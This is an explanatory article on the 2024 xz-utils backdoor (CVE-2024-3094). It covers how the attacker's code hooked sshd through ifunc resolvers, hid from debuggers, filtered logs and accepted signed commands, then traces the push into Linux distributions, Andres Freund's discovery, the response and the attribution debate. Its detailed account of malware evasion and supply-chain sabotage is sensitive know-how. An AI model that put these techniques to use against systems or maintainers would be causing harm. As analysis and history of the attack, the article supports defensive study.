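| Part holding the encrypted object file | 31,264 | 31,232 |
| Part holding the longer script | 2,228 | 2,475 |
| Object file after unpacking | 88,792 | 88,664 |

Version 5.6.1 also used a different key for the substitution cipher and ran the RC4 variant through 8,192 preparatory rounds instead of 4,096. Freund noticed that the object file no longer contained function names, which made it harder to analyse.

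Version 5.6.1 also added a test for Linux at the start of the short script, repeated five times in a row. Coldwind joked that the attacker was making up for having forgotten it in 5.6.0. He may be partly right, because the older test in the longer script negates only the first half of its condition and so lets through x86-64 machines running other operating systems. Version 5.6.1 added a Linux test to the longer script too, but it has no effect because it lacks the spaces around an equals sign.

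The most revealing change in 5.6.1 was a way to add more scripts later. The longer script searches the test directory for a file containing two particular strings, takes whatever lies between them, deciphers and decompresses it, and runs the result. It does this once during configure and once during compilation, with a different pair of strings each time. No file in either release contains any of these strings, so the mechanism had nothing to run yet.

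Cox and Coldwind both conclude that Jia Tan wanted to avoid rewriting the same two test files again. He could have changed how the backdoor was installed by adding another test file to a directory already full of them, without a new excuse or a change to build-to-host.m4. Someone who builds such a mechanism expects to keep the access for several more releases. Both versions also contain commands that run the contents of variables with meaningless names, which the scripts never set. According to Cox, these may have been further places to add code later, or leftovers from the attacker's debugging.

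### The Landlock check

Version 5.6.1 contained another piece of sabotage, unrelated to sshd. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up rights it does not need, such as access to most files. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* (2026) describes it as a way to limit the harm from bugs and malicious behaviour. The xz command can use it to restrict its own access before handling a file from an untrusted source.

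On 26 February Jia Tan changed the test that checks whether the Landlock sandbox is available when xz is compiled. The stated reason was sound. The old test only looked for a header file, which some systems have without the system calls that Landlock needs. The new test compiles a tiny program that refers to those calls. In CMakeLists.txt, one line of that program was a single dot, a syntax error. The program could never compile, so the build always treated Landlock as missing and, unless the packager had explicitly required it, left the sandbox out without a warning.

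In Freund's thread, Loganaden Velvindron traced the line to Jia Tan. Cox's timeline lists Collin as the committer and suggests he probably overlooked the dot. Collin deleted the dot in a patch dated 30 March, *CMake* (2024), and described the check as sabotaged.

The fault did little damage. CMake is an alternative to the autoconf build system, and sjw knew of no distribution that used it for xz. Nor could sjw reproduce the fault with autoconf, although Cox's timeline places it in the configure script. Jia Tan mentioned the change in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, a request to Ubuntu that called 5.6.1 a bugfix release. He said the CMake and Landlock fixes would not affect Ubuntu, and that part was apparently true.

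Nobody has established what the dot was for. The sandbox protects the xz command and has no part in liblzma, so disabling it did not help the backdoor in sshd. Cox thinks the change was preparation for something else. An attacker who planned to plant a flaw in the xz command would have wanted to disable the sandbox first, but nobody has found such a flaw. A stray dot is also an easy typing mistake, and people would probably have taken it for one if any other contributor had added it.

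## What the backdoor did inside the SSH server

The attacker's code inside liblzma did nothing until a program loaded the library. Its source code has never appeared, so researchers disassembled the machine code and ran infected servers under a debugger to see what it did.

### Why the code could run so early

When sshd calls a function in a shared library, it looks up the function's address in a table in its own memory, the global offset table. The dynamic linker fills in the addresses, either one at a time as the program needs them or all at once at the start. If the table stays writable, an attacker who exploits a memory bug can replace a function's address so that the next call to it runs the attacker's code. Many builders therefore have the linker fill in the whole table at the start and then make it read-only. Freund found that his copy of sshd worked this way.

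For most functions, the linker only looks up an address. For a function that uses ifunc, it runs a resolver, a small piece of the library's own code that examines the processor and returns the address of the most suitable version. If the linker determines every address at startup, it also runs the resolvers then, before it locks the table. Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* that the backdoor could therefore change the table from code in a resolver. The linker then locked the table with the attacker's change in place.

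Because sshd doesn't use liblzma for compression, the library's resolvers might never have run if the linker had looked up each address only when it was needed. The attacker's build script added the option for early resolution to liblzma's linker settings if it was missing, and stopped if it found the word "lazy" among them.

liblzma got its resolvers from the ifunc patches that Hans Jansen sent on 22 June 2023. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin merged the pair and reworked the final commit, which Jia Tan then merged. A faster checksum is a respectable reason for such a change, and Cox allows that it could have been innocent by itself. But a library's ordinary start-up code runs only after the linker has locked the tables. Without a resolver, the attacker would have had to unlock sshd's table again, which is possible but more conspicuous, or design a different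 backdoor. Jansen returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored release, and Cox found no other trace of him on the internet.

### From the resolver to sshd's signature check

liblzma has resolvers for two checksum functions, crc32 and crc64. In an infected copy both call the attacker's function `_get_cpuid`, whose name has one underscore fewer at the start than the genuine one. The pseudonymous analyst smx-smx, in *[WIP] XZ Backdoor Analysis and symbol mapping*, traced the two calls. The call from crc32 only raises a counter and returns the normal answer about the processor. The call from crc64 starts the backdoor. It puts the address of its main routine into liblzma's table in place of the function that queries the processor, calls that entry, and then restores the old address. To someone following the program, this looks like one more question about the processor.

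The main routine locates the other libraries in memory and reads their lists of functions to find what it needs to intercept `RSA_public_decrypt`, a function in the encryption library libcrypto. Despite the function's name, sshd uses it to check signatures made with RSA, a common type of key. The search is slow and caused the login delay that Freund noticed.

When the resolver runs, the linker has not yet processed sshd's own table. Freund pointed out in a comment on smx-smx's analysis that this is too early to redirect sshd's calls directly. The backdoor therefore leaves a temporary hook in the linker, a piece of code that the linker will call later.

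The hook exploits the linker's auditing feature, which lets a developer register a library that the linker notifies whenever it resolves a function name. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, the backdoor skips the registration and alters the linker's internal records in memory. It finds those records with its own small disassembler, which reads the linker's machine instructions to see which addresses they refer to.

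From then on, the linker calls the backdoor as it works through the functions that sshd needs. When the linker reaches `RSA_public_decrypt`, the backdoor saves the real address, writes its own into the table and removes the hook. The linker then finishes its work and locks the table, and sshd starts.

The security company Binarly found two alternative targets to `RSA_public_decrypt`: `RSA_get0_key` and `EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA` (*liblzma.so infection*, 2024). The backdoor needs only one of the three functions and stops looking after its first success. Binarly could trigger the backdoor only through `RSA_public_decrypt`.

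### When the backdoor stayed silent

Before installing the hook, the backdoor checks its surroundings. If something is wrong, it returns the ordinary answer about the processor, and both liblzma and sshd carry on as usual. Binarly and Freund found that it stays inactive in these cases:

- The program's name is anything other than `/usr/sbin/sshd`. (Securelist gives `/usr/bin/sshd`, probably by mistake, since Freund got the backdoor to run under the other path.)
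- Someone has started sshd with the option `-d`, which turns on debugging, or with no arguments at all.
- The environment, the list of settings that a program receives when it starts, contains `TERM`, `LINES`, `DISPLAY` or `WAYLAND_DISPLAY`. These suggest that a person is sitting at a terminal or a desktop.
- The environment contains one of five settings that change or report on the linker's work, such as `LD_DEBUG`.

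A server that systemd starts in the background usually passes these tests. If an administrator starts sshd by hand from a terminal, `TERM` is set and the program appears to work normally, as it did for Freund at first. He also found that `LANG`, the language setting, had to be present, a condition that is not on Binarly's list.

Other checks target debuggers. A debugger usually pauses a program at a given function by overwriting the function's first bytes. Every function in the backdoor begins with the same instruction, and smx-smx found code that checks whether that instruction is intact. Freund noticed that the backdoor seemed to detect the recording debugger rr and, in some situations, the common debugger gdb.

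Searching the library for suspicious words also reveals little. Michael Karcher, a reverse engineer who posted in Freund's thread, found no text in the backdoor's code, readable or scrambled. The backdoor runs the text it finds in memory, character by character, through one large decision tree that ends in a number. According to Securelist, the name `system`, which belongs to the function that runs a command, gives 2552. The backdoor compares these numbers, so it doesn't need to contain the name. It also disguises some of its searches for functions as calls to liblzma's memory allocator, passing the number for a name where the allocator would expect a size.

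One environment setting, `yolAbejyiejuvnup=Evjtgvsh5okmkAvj`, has no ordinary use. A message on Openwall (2024) reported that it works as a kill switch, because the backdoor stays inactive if the setting is present when sshd starts. Securelist believed the backdoor looked for no other setting, but Binarly's longer list fits Freund's experiments with `TERM` better. Binarly also found that almost any string in the decision tree would have the same effect, and that no other code refers to this one. This is a guess, but the attacker may have included it to protect his own machines.

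### One login

The attacker's message arrives in an SSH certificate. Some organisations use certificates to avoid copying every user's key to every server. A central authority signs each user's key, and the server accepts any key it has signed. An OpenSSH certificate includes the authority's public key, and sshd uses that key to check the signature as it reads the certificate, before login. A stranger can therefore invent an authority and make sshd call `RSA_public_decrypt` with a key of his choice. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda worked this out in notes that another reader copied into Freund's thread. Freund added that such a certificate reaches the function however the server is configured.

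An RSA public key consists mostly of one very large number, the modulus. In the attacker's certificate, the modulus of the invented authority's key holds a message. The programmer amlweems described the message's format in *Exploration of the xz backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)*, the guide to a set of tools called xzbot.

The message opens with three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, which take up 16 bytes. The backdoor calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. The result has to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it selects the command, so 1 × 1 + 1 selects command 2. Only four of the 2⁶⁴ possible results are valid, so an honest user's key will practically never pass. If a key fails, the backdoor passes it to the real `RSA_public_decrypt`.

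The backdoor then decrypts the other 240 bytes with the ChaCha20 cipher, using the first 32 bytes of the attacker's public key as the decryption key. Every infected library contains that public key, so anyone who obtains a message can read it. Only the signature inside the message prevents other people from forging one.

That signature uses Ed448, a scheme in which a private key makes signatures and a public key can only check them. The attacker's signature covers the command number, five bytes of settings, the command itself and a hash, or fingerprint, of the host key that identifies the server to clients. The backdoor calculates the hash from the host keys of the machine it is running on. If the signature isn't valid for any of them, the backdoor again calls the real function.

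Each message therefore works on only one server, or on several that share a host key, as carelessly cloned machines sometimes do. The attacker had to sign a new message for every target, though he could easily obtain the host key, because a server presents it to everyone who connects. Securelist's *Hook analysis* explains this as a defence against researchers, who might otherwise record a command on one server and replay it on another. None of the fields amlweems lists identifies the time or the session, so the same message would presumably work twice on the same server, but only to repeat the same command.

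To test the backdoor without the attacker's private key, amlweems replaced the public key in an infected library with his own. He then sent a command that wrote the current user's identity to a file. The client reported a failed connection, but the file appeared on the server and listed the user as root. The command had run before any login, as a child of sshd's privileged process, and left no log entry at the normal logging level.

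In early notes, Valsorda described the backdoor as a way to run commands and ruled out a login bypass. The notes reflect what was known on 30 March 2024. The account by amlweems was also incomplete, with commands 1 and 3 listed as unknown. Securelist and Binarly later supplied the missing details.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Intercepts sshd's check of whether a key may log in, so that further keys can carry more instructions |
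| 1 | Lets the attacker log in with any password, as an ordinary user or as root |
| 2 | Runs a command as root or as another user |
| 3 | Ends the connection |

Commands 0 and 1 also allow root to log in where the administrator has forbidden it. Command 2 lets the attacker do anything on a machine, but an interactive session is more convenient, and the attacker worked hard to hide such sessions. Securelist found that the backdoor can filter sshd's log. It lets through the message that a connection has closed, rewrites a successful login as a failed attempt and drops everything else. To an administrator reading the log, the attacker's login would look like the failed attempts that any server on the internet receives.

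### The hidden public key

The attacker hid a finished public key in the backdoor's instructions. Until Securelist's analysts discovered this, the backdoor seemed to generate the public key before any private key existed, which should be impossible because a public key is calculated from the private one.

An x86 processor often accepts two byte codes for the same instruction, such as copying a value from one register (a small storage location inside the processor) to another. The choice doesn't affect what the program does, so it can carry one hidden bit of information. The backdoor scans 456 of its own instructions and collects one bit from each to form the 57 bytes of an encrypted Ed448 public key. It decrypts the key only when a message with a valid opening arrives.

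The method Securelist describes for hiding the key kept it out of the library's data, where an analyst would look first. The method can hide any message, so the attacker could have put the same key into each new version. Binarly concludes that the attackers clearly meant to use a different key for each version, but this doesn't follow from its point that a change to the code would probably change the key as well.

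### Who could use the backdoor, and who could detect it

Unlike many backdoors, which a rival can use after discovering them, this one was useless to anyone without the private key, even after researchers had published every step of the check. Binarly adds that an outsider could not exploit a programming error in the command code either, because the backdoor runs that code only after verifying the signature.

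For everyone except the attacker, sshd worked normally. It still accepted correct keys and rejected wrong ones, because the real `RSA_public_decrypt` checked them. The only problem users could notice was slower logins.

This also kept defenders from searching for infected servers over the network. When security teams learn of a serious flaw, they often send a harmless test message to many machines and note which ones react. But an infected server answers a malformed or wrongly signed message exactly as a clean server would, and testers could not sign one correctly. Valsorda concluded in Freund's thread that nobody could write a reliable, reusable scanner unless the backdoor turned out to contain a bug. The slow login was visible from outside, but logins can be slow for many reasons.

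Defenders had to examine each machine from the inside. Freund attached a script by Vegard Nossum to his disclosure that estimates whether the local sshd is vulnerable. Defenders can also detect attempts to use the backdoor with a change to OpenSSH, published by amlweems, that turns a server into a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. The server logs every certificate whose opening numbers fit the backdoor's format, and the server's owner can read the command inside because the encryption key is public.

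### What remains unexplained

Researchers understand the route from the resolver to the command well, because amlweems and Binarly both ran it from end to end with a replacement key. The purpose of the third target function, `EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA`, is less clear. Securelist could not find it in sshd 9.7p1, the version it studied. OpenSSH's separate key-generation program does use the function, so the backdoor's reference to it may be left over from the attacker's own key-generation tool. Alternatively, the reference may have been meant for a rare or outdated sshd.

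Freund noticed that the temporary hook also changes two other values that the linker uses. These changes lead the linker to do nothing, and he wondered why the hook made them. Cox could not see why the build script altered both resolvers when one would have been enough, and suggested that the attacker wanted them to look alike in a debugger.

The two releases also differ in ways that nobody had analysed when Cox last updated his timeline on 3 April 2024. Binarly worked from 5.6.1, so its findings may not hold in every detail for 5.6.0. The *xzre* project by smx-smx loads the attacker's object file for study. He advises people to run it only in an isolated environment until someone has understood the full code. His original notes were still labelled "WIP" (work in progress) in January 2026.

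## March 2024: the push into Linux distributions and the discovery

The backdoor in version 5.6.0, published on 24 February 2024, was useless to the attacker until distributions built that version and people installed it. Freund exposed the backdoor 34 days after the release. In the meantime, Jia Tan was working against two deadlines. Ubuntu and Fedora were both preparing April releases, and a version of xz that missed them would have to wait about half a year for the next ones. The second deadline came from systemd, whose developers decided on 5 March to stop loading liblzma into every program that used libsystemd.

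### How 5.6.0 entered Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora

Debian seems to have needed no persuading to package xz 5.6. Debian's *stable changelog* lists the developer Sebastian Andrzej Siewior as the author of most xz uploads since the end of 2020. He put two test versions of the 5.6 series into Debian's experimental branch, on 31 January and 15 February, then uploaded 5.6.0 to unstable on the morning of 26 February and a small correction two days later.

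Ubuntu automatically copies many new packages from Debian unstable while it is preparing a release. At the end of February, a developer requested the new version on Ubuntu's bug tracker (Launchpad, *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*) because it had decompressed files 60 per cent faster in tests on x86-64 processors. Someone then pointed out that Ubuntu had already copied it. The request looks genuine, and because version 5.6.0 was faster, honest people had a good reason to want it.

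Jia Tan pushed Fedora to adopt the new version of xz. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, he began writing to Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer involved in packaging xz, on 27 February. Jones (2024) recalled on Fedora's developer list that Jia Tan had been "very insistent" about the update. Fedora built 5.6.0 for both Fedora 40, due in April, and Rawhide, the development branch that would become Fedora 41.

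### The change in systemd

On 29 February the GitHub user teknoraver proposed that systemd load its compression libraries only when it needed them. The stated reason, which Solar Designer quoted in Freund's thread, was to shrink the small file system that Linux unpacks early in start-up. systemd's developers merged the change on 5 March and fixed a build error the next day. One of them explained in *A backdoor in xz* that libsystemd would now load liblzma only if a program tried to read the system log and came across a file compressed with xz. sshd never does this, so the change would have cut off the backdoor's route into it.

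Several people, including Freund, suspect that the change hurried the attacker. On the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), Freund said the attackers had not seemed ready to go live. He had found it odd that Jia Tan added the test files about 20 hours before the release and only afterwards added a test that used them.

The dates only partly fit this theory. Version 5.6.0 was already out when teknoraver made the proposal, and Jia Tan had written to Jones two days earlier. According to Cox's timeline, the idea had come up twice in late January, so someone who followed systemd closely could have known about it. But Jia Tan was adding test files by 22 January, and the April releases are enough to explain why he wanted a new version out in February. The systemd change better explains his haste in March.

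### The crashes and the Valgrind errors

Gentoo users began to see crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out. Cox thinks an ordinary bug in the new ifunc code caused them, since the backdoor was not active on Gentoo. Jia Tan committed two fixes on 5 March, and Cox considers both genuine.

The backdoor itself caused a different fault. On 4 March Jones added an example to a public Red Hat bug report, *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024). He had written a program that does nothing, linked it with liblzma and run it under Valgrind. Valgrind reported that the program wrote eight bytes to memory it should not touch. Its output included the name `_get_cpuid`, the function through which the backdoor starts.

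The error came from a wrong assumption about the layout of the stack, the area of memory where running functions keep their temporary data. Compilers can use a processor register, the frame pointer, to mark where each function's part of the stack begins. This makes a program's performance easier to measure but changes the stack's layout. Freund told Oxide and Friends that, as he understood it, the backdoor was written for the layout without frame pointers and wrote to the wrong place when they were present. Fedora had just made frame pointers its default, and Freund used them in his own tests.

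Jia Tan could blame the Valgrind errors on ifunc because the backdoor ran inside an ifunc resolver and the library had just had a real ifunc bug. On 8 March he committed what he presented as a fix, which Cox calls a misdirection. He actually fixed the errors a day later by replacing the two test files. The release notes for 5.6.1, quoted in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, list two ifunc bugs and describe the second as causing liblzma to "falsely report an invalid write", although the invalid write was real.

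Fedora's packagers told Jia Tan about the errors and, in the meantime, switched off ifunc in both branches. This also removed the backdoor, because the attacker's build script skipped any build without ifunc. When 5.6.1 arrived, Fedora 40 was already in its pre-beta freeze, so it kept 5.6.0 with ifunc off. Fedora 41 took the new version and switched ifunc back on. Jones thought his team would have been very unlikely to find the malicious code, even after days of inspecting the tarball.

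### The campaign for 5.6.1

Siewior had packaged 5.6.0 for Debian within two days, but 5.6.1 was still not in Debian sixteen days after its release. On 25 March Hans Jansen, who had sent the ifunc patches, filed a bug report asking Debian to update. Other accounts supported him. Cox noticed that their email addresses followed the same pattern as those of the 2022 sockpuppets.

Siewior uploaded 5.6.1 on the evening of 27 March, and his changelog entry closes the bug report that requested it. He might well have uploaded it without the request, since he had packaged many earlier releases. The accounts that asked for it may have saved the attacker a few days.

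Jia Tan himself asked Ubuntu to take the new version from Debian in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, which is time-stamped 12:45 UTC on 28 March. He introduced himself as one of the upstream maintainers. He mainly argued that the new version stopped Valgrind warnings that appeared for every program linked to liblzma and could disrupt automatic tests. The backdoor had caused those warnings, and he was now using the fix to get an improved version of the backdoor accepted. Debian's security team already knew about the backdoor by then.

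### How Freund found it

Freund works on PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. In March 2024 he was testing a colleague's change that might slow the database by 1 or 2 per cent in one situation. To measure such a small difference, he needed an otherwise idle machine. His results varied more than he liked, and when he looked for other activity he saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time.

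The machine was reachable from the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in to any server they find. It rejected these attempts immediately, which should have taken almost no work. Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. It showed that sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, even though sshd had no reason to compress or decompress anything. The profiler could not find a function name for the liblzma code that was running.

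This reminded him that about a month earlier, after he had installed some package updates, Valgrind had started reporting errors during his automatic tests of PostgreSQL. He had looked into them briefly, then left on a trip and forgotten about them. His shell history, the record of commands he had typed, helped him reconstruct what he had seen. The same names appeared in the old Valgrind reports and the new profile.

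To measure the effect, Freund timed attempts to log in with a nonexistent username. An attempt took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The client program used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so it spent the extra half-second waiting for the server.

Freund noticed the processor use first and only later used the delay as a test. He explained this in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), correcting the popular story that he became suspicious when he noticed the delay while logging in. He found that he could run the test without logging in, because asking sshd to print its help text was enough to start the backdoor. On an older machine, this took about 0.5 seconds when the backdoor was active and 0.01 seconds when it was not.

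He needed a quick test like this because the problem kept disappearing. It went away when he started sshd from a terminal, and sometimes when he rebuilt the library. He once compiled the clean source archive that GitHub generates from the repository, and concluded that Debian must have built xz incorrectly.

Freund then found that the delay came before sshd reached its own code, and even before the libraries ran their normal start-up functions. A program as small as sshd should spend almost no time at that stage. The backdoor's countermeasures made debuggers unreliable, so he used Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that records the exact path through a program. He compared runs with the backdoor active and inactive to see where they diverged. He also noticed that the build compiled the same file more than once and replaced the result with one roughly 50 kilobytes larger.

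Freund still thought someone had attacked Debian, or that its xz packager was responsible. He had started writing a report on that basis when he found the same code in the upstream tarball. Normally he would have written privately to the project's security contact, but that was Jia Tan. Freund said on Oxide and Friends that a warning would only have prompted the attacker to exploit every vulnerable machine he could find while there was still time.

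Accounts differ by a day on when Freund reported the backdoor. Cox dates both the discovery and the private reports to 28 March. Red Hat, in an account of its own response, says Freund wrote to Debian's security team on Wednesday 27 March and that it briefed its own executives early on Thursday. That makes the 27th more likely, and Cox may have meant the later message to other distributions. Freund probably found the backdoor a little earlier, because he remembered a few days passing between his first firm suspicion and the report. If Red Hat is right, Freund sent his report on the same day that Siewior uploaded 5.6.1.

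### Luck and skill

Freund wrote in *A backdoor in xz*, on the day of the disclosure, that finding the backdoor had "really required a lot of coincidences." One was Debian's delay in taking 5.6.1, since he doubted that he would have found the backdoor in that version. He also doubted that he would have found it without the earlier Valgrind errors. In other years, he had spent that part of PostgreSQL's release cycle reviewing code and had done little performance work.

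His machine's setup also made the processor use easier to notice. It was a workstation with two server processors, whose individual cores are slower than a modern laptop's, and he had turned off the feature that briefly raises their speed, so each burst of activity lasted longer. He had also disabled password logins. He said that with them enabled, he could plausibly have attributed the processor use to the cryptography involved in checking passwords.

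The delay came from the backdoor's slow search for function names as sshd started. Freund thought the attackers could have avoided most of it by leaving most of this work until someone connected. The start-up delay might then have been tens of milliseconds, and he would probably not have noticed it.

Other people had some of the same evidence. Anyone who read Jones's example on 4 March could have asked why a program that does nothing was writing to the wrong part of memory. But the packagers had a plausible explanation from a maintainer they trusted, and a way to make the error go away. Freund had silenced the warning too, and later thought that the Valgrind reports alone should have been enough. He was skilled enough to connect two minor oddities that appeared weeks apart, and he knew enough about the dynamic linker to see that the ordinary explanations did not work. He was also stubborn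 enough to spend most of a day on sshd when he had kept that day free of meetings for his own work.

### Private notice and public warning

Debian's security team passed the report to Red Hat, and Freund also wrote to a private mailing list for the security staff of Linux distributions. Many companies that might have been affected were not on that list, so Red Hat brought in CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to open a shared case, which 48 organisations joined.

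Red Hat gave the backdoor the identifier CVE-2024-3094. CVE numbers normally identify software flaws, and the organisations that assign them had deliberately excluded malware. Red Hat decided this case was different because the malicious code was part of the vendor's own product and everyone dealing with it needed a common name.

The participants disagreed about how long to keep the matter secret. Some wanted to publish at once, but Solar Designer proposed waiting a day. He later explained in Freund's thread that the delay would let distributions prepare clean packages for users to install when they heard the news. He added that nobody knew how the attacker would react, so it seemed better to have fewer vulnerable machines by then. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy replied that he would have argued for immediate public discussion. Freund said he would have hesitated to use the private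 list at all if distributions had not had a short time to prepare.

Freund did not yet know that the backdoor required a secret key, and he was afraid that other criminals would work out how to use it. That danger did not exist, which weakens one argument for the delay. The attacker could have used the extra day, but his request to Ubuntu on 28 March suggests that he had not yet heard about the discovery.

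Debian's security team prepared its reversal at 14:59 UTC that day, a little over two hours after Jia Tan's request. Package tools treat only a higher version number as an update, so the team packaged the old code as `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`. The changelog did not mention a backdoor. Early the next morning, Alex Murray turned down the request in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, giving Debian's reversal as the only reason. Another reader of the request had checked Debian's changelog and could not see why Debian had gone back to the old code.

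Freund posted his public message at 15:51 UTC on Good Friday, twelve hours after Murray's. Debian issued its advisory almost immediately, and CISA and Red Hat published warnings the same day. Freund apologised for the timing, just before a holiday weekend for many people.

### Cleaning up

Going back to an older version of xz was quick, but it was harder to be sure whether machines that had run the new one were safe, especially those that compiled other software. Red Hat reinstalled all its systems that had used the affected Fedora versions. On 30 March Debian stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines from its stable release.

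Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, could not rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages during compilation. It postponed the beta of Ubuntu 24.04 by a week, then deleted and rebuilt the release's binary packages on fresh machines.

GitHub suspended Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts and closed the xz repository. In his first statement, which Solar Designer copied into Freund's thread, Collin explained that the xz website was also offline because GitHub hosted it. He got his account back on 2 April, and the repository reopened a week later. On 29 May he published version 5.6.2 without the backdoor. Debian accepted that version in mid-June.

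### How far the backdoor had spread

Almost all the affected editions were for development or for users who want the newest software. Debian's advisory, quoted in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, covers its testing, unstable and experimental branches, but no stable version. It lists test versions of xz from 1 February onwards as compromised, although Jia Tan added the malicious files only on 23 February. Debian was presumably being cautious while the facts were still unclear.

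Fedora Rawhide had 5.6.1 with the backdoor. The first Fedora 40 packages of 5.6.0 had ifunc switched on, and Red Hat confirmed that nightly builds of the beta were affected. Michael (2024) used Fedora's developer list to correct early reports that something in Fedora 40's build environment had kept the malicious code from working. The development version of Ubuntu 24.04 had also received 5.6.0. RH-ISAC's *Red Hat Warns of Urgent XZ Tools Vulnerability, Impacts Major Linux Distros* also lists openSUSE Tumbleweed and Kali Linux, two distributions that update continuously, as affected.

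Nobody is known to have used the backdoor against a real server. Ars Technica reported at the time, in an article quoted by Schneier on Security, that no one had seen the attacker upload any code, and Red Hat found no sign of further tampering on affected systems. This is fairly weak evidence, since the backdoor could hide its own logins. A better reason to think the attacker used it little, if at all, is that he had little to gain by doing so in March. Few valuable servers ran the affected editions then, and an early intrusion could have exposed the operation a month before the April releases.

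### If Freund had not noticed

Schneier on Security described the backdoor as weeks away from both Debian and Red Hat Linux. That estimate is too short for their stable server editions, because Debian 13 came out in August 2025 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 in May 2025. Ubuntu 24.04 was the large server release that was only weeks away.

The systemd change first appeared in version 256, in June 2024. Both April releases used version 255, so the change would have come too late for them.

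| Stable release | Date | xz it would probably have had | libsystemd loads liblzma at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 24.04 | April 2024 | 5.6.0 or 5.6.1, with the backdoor | Yes |
| Fedora 40 | April 2024 | 5.6.0 without ifunc, so no backdoor at first | Yes |
| Fedora 41 | October 2024 | 5.6.1 or later, with the backdoor | No |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | May 2025 | Uncertain | No |
| Debian 13 | August 2025 | A later version, probably with the backdoor | No |

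Ubuntu 24.04 would have been the most serious case. Version 5.6.0 still had to pass Ubuntu's tests, so its inclusion was not certain. But Jia Tan had described 5.6.1 as containing only bug fixes, and distributions accept that kind of update late in preparing a release. Ubuntu's package list shows that 24.04 shipped with Debian's reverted version instead.

A stable Ubuntu release normally keeps the same main version of systemd throughout its life and receives only selected fixes. The systemd developers had made the liblzma change to save space, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to add it to 24.04. Because standard support for that release lasts five years, the backdoor could have remained usable on servers running it until 2029, unless somebody found it first. Distributions that update continuously would have closed the route into sshd within a few months, as they adopted the new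 systemd.

Fedora 40 would have been safe as long as its packagers kept ifunc off. They had already switched it back on for Fedora 41, and Jia Tan would surely have pressed them to do the same for 40. If they had done so, Fedora 40 users could have been exposed until support ended in May 2025.

Existing Debian servers were never close to receiving the backdoor through normal updates. Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* still lists version 5.4.1 for Debian 12, the stable edition at the time. It is less clear how close Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 came to including the backdoor. A Red Hat bug report from its development mentions xz 5.4.6, but that older version may have been a result of the rollback. Jones complained there that the package still contained Jia Tan's public key, in a file with his name on it. With that key, Red Hat's packagers could have verified another release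 from Jia Tan.

From summer 2024, the attacker would have needed a different route into sshd on new systems. He controlled the upstream project and had a way to add more code, so he could have looked for one.

It is unclear how long the backdoor would have stayed secret. Freund said he went back and forth on this, but did not think discovery would have taken years. He thought the most realistic way to discover it was for somebody to investigate an actual break-in. A stable release would also have preserved the attackers' mistakes. They could have made later versions of xz faster, but every Ubuntu 24.04 server would have kept the slow code until Ubuntu accepted an update, giving many more people the chance to wonder what sshd was doing.

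## Who was behind Jia Tan

By December 2026, no government, court or company had publicly named the person or organisation behind Jia Tan. *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (Sherman and Bibaud, 2025) described it as unknown whether a government, or someone working for one, was behind the name. Mastronardi argued in July 2026 that nobody may ever identify the operator.

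In *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies*, published by the Australian news outlet The Nightly, King reports that a Chinese citizen boasted of being behind the attack in a chat with other hackers 48 hours after Freund's disclosure. The man said he had two partners, one who ran the GitHub account and one who wrote the backdoor, and that he had poisoned another open source project as well. King describes him as the son of a senior official but does not name him. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, responded with general advice and did not accuse anyone.

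Most of what the man said about the attack was already in Freund's public message. Nobody has confirmed the partners or the second project. The real attacker could easily prove his claim by signing a message with the backdoor's private key, since anyone could check the signature. Nobody appears to have done this.

### Time zones

Most of the public argument about Jia Tan's location relies on timestamps from Git, the program that records xz's history. For each commit, Git records when the author wrote the change and when somebody entered it into the repository. Each time includes its difference from UTC, the world's reference time, so +0800 means eight hours ahead, as in China or Singapore.

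Within days of the disclosure, two researchers, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, argued that Jia Tan had only pretended to be in East Asia. Nearly all his commits carried the time zone +0800, but a few carried +0200 in winter or +0300 in summer, which matches Eastern Europe and Israel. Karty and Henniger thought he had forgotten to change his computer's settings before making those commits. They also thought his hours fitted an Eastern European working day, and noticed that he worked through Lunar New Year but not at Christmas or New Year.

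Alejandro Colomar, who maintains the Linux manual pages, took the idea further on the mailing list where Freund had disclosed the backdoor. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) counted 690 commits with Jia Tan as author, of which 676 had the time zone +0800, ten had +0300 and four had +0200. The fourteen commits outside +0800 contain ten distinct changes, because his search also counted copies on separate branches.

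Colomar ruled out Moscow because its clocks do not change, and considered Israel the best candidate, partly because of its history of such operations. He guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and travelled to his agency for special work, and suggested that an investigating state look at flights between the two countries. This theory did not fit two commits from 27 June 2023, when Jia Tan seemed to write one change in the +0300 time zone and commit another in +0800 an hour and a half later. Colomar concluded that at least two people had used the account.

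The programmer Joey Hess (2024) replied in the same thread with a more ordinary explanation. Many of the odd commits listed Jia Tan as author but Collin as committer, and they looked like patches that Collin had applied from email or rearranged. Doing so can replace the original time with one from the maintainer's computer. Collin lives in Finland, one of more than a dozen countries that Colomar later listed as using +0200 in winter and +0300 in summer. Vegard Nossum (2024) added that Collin had already hinted at "normal boring maintainer edits".

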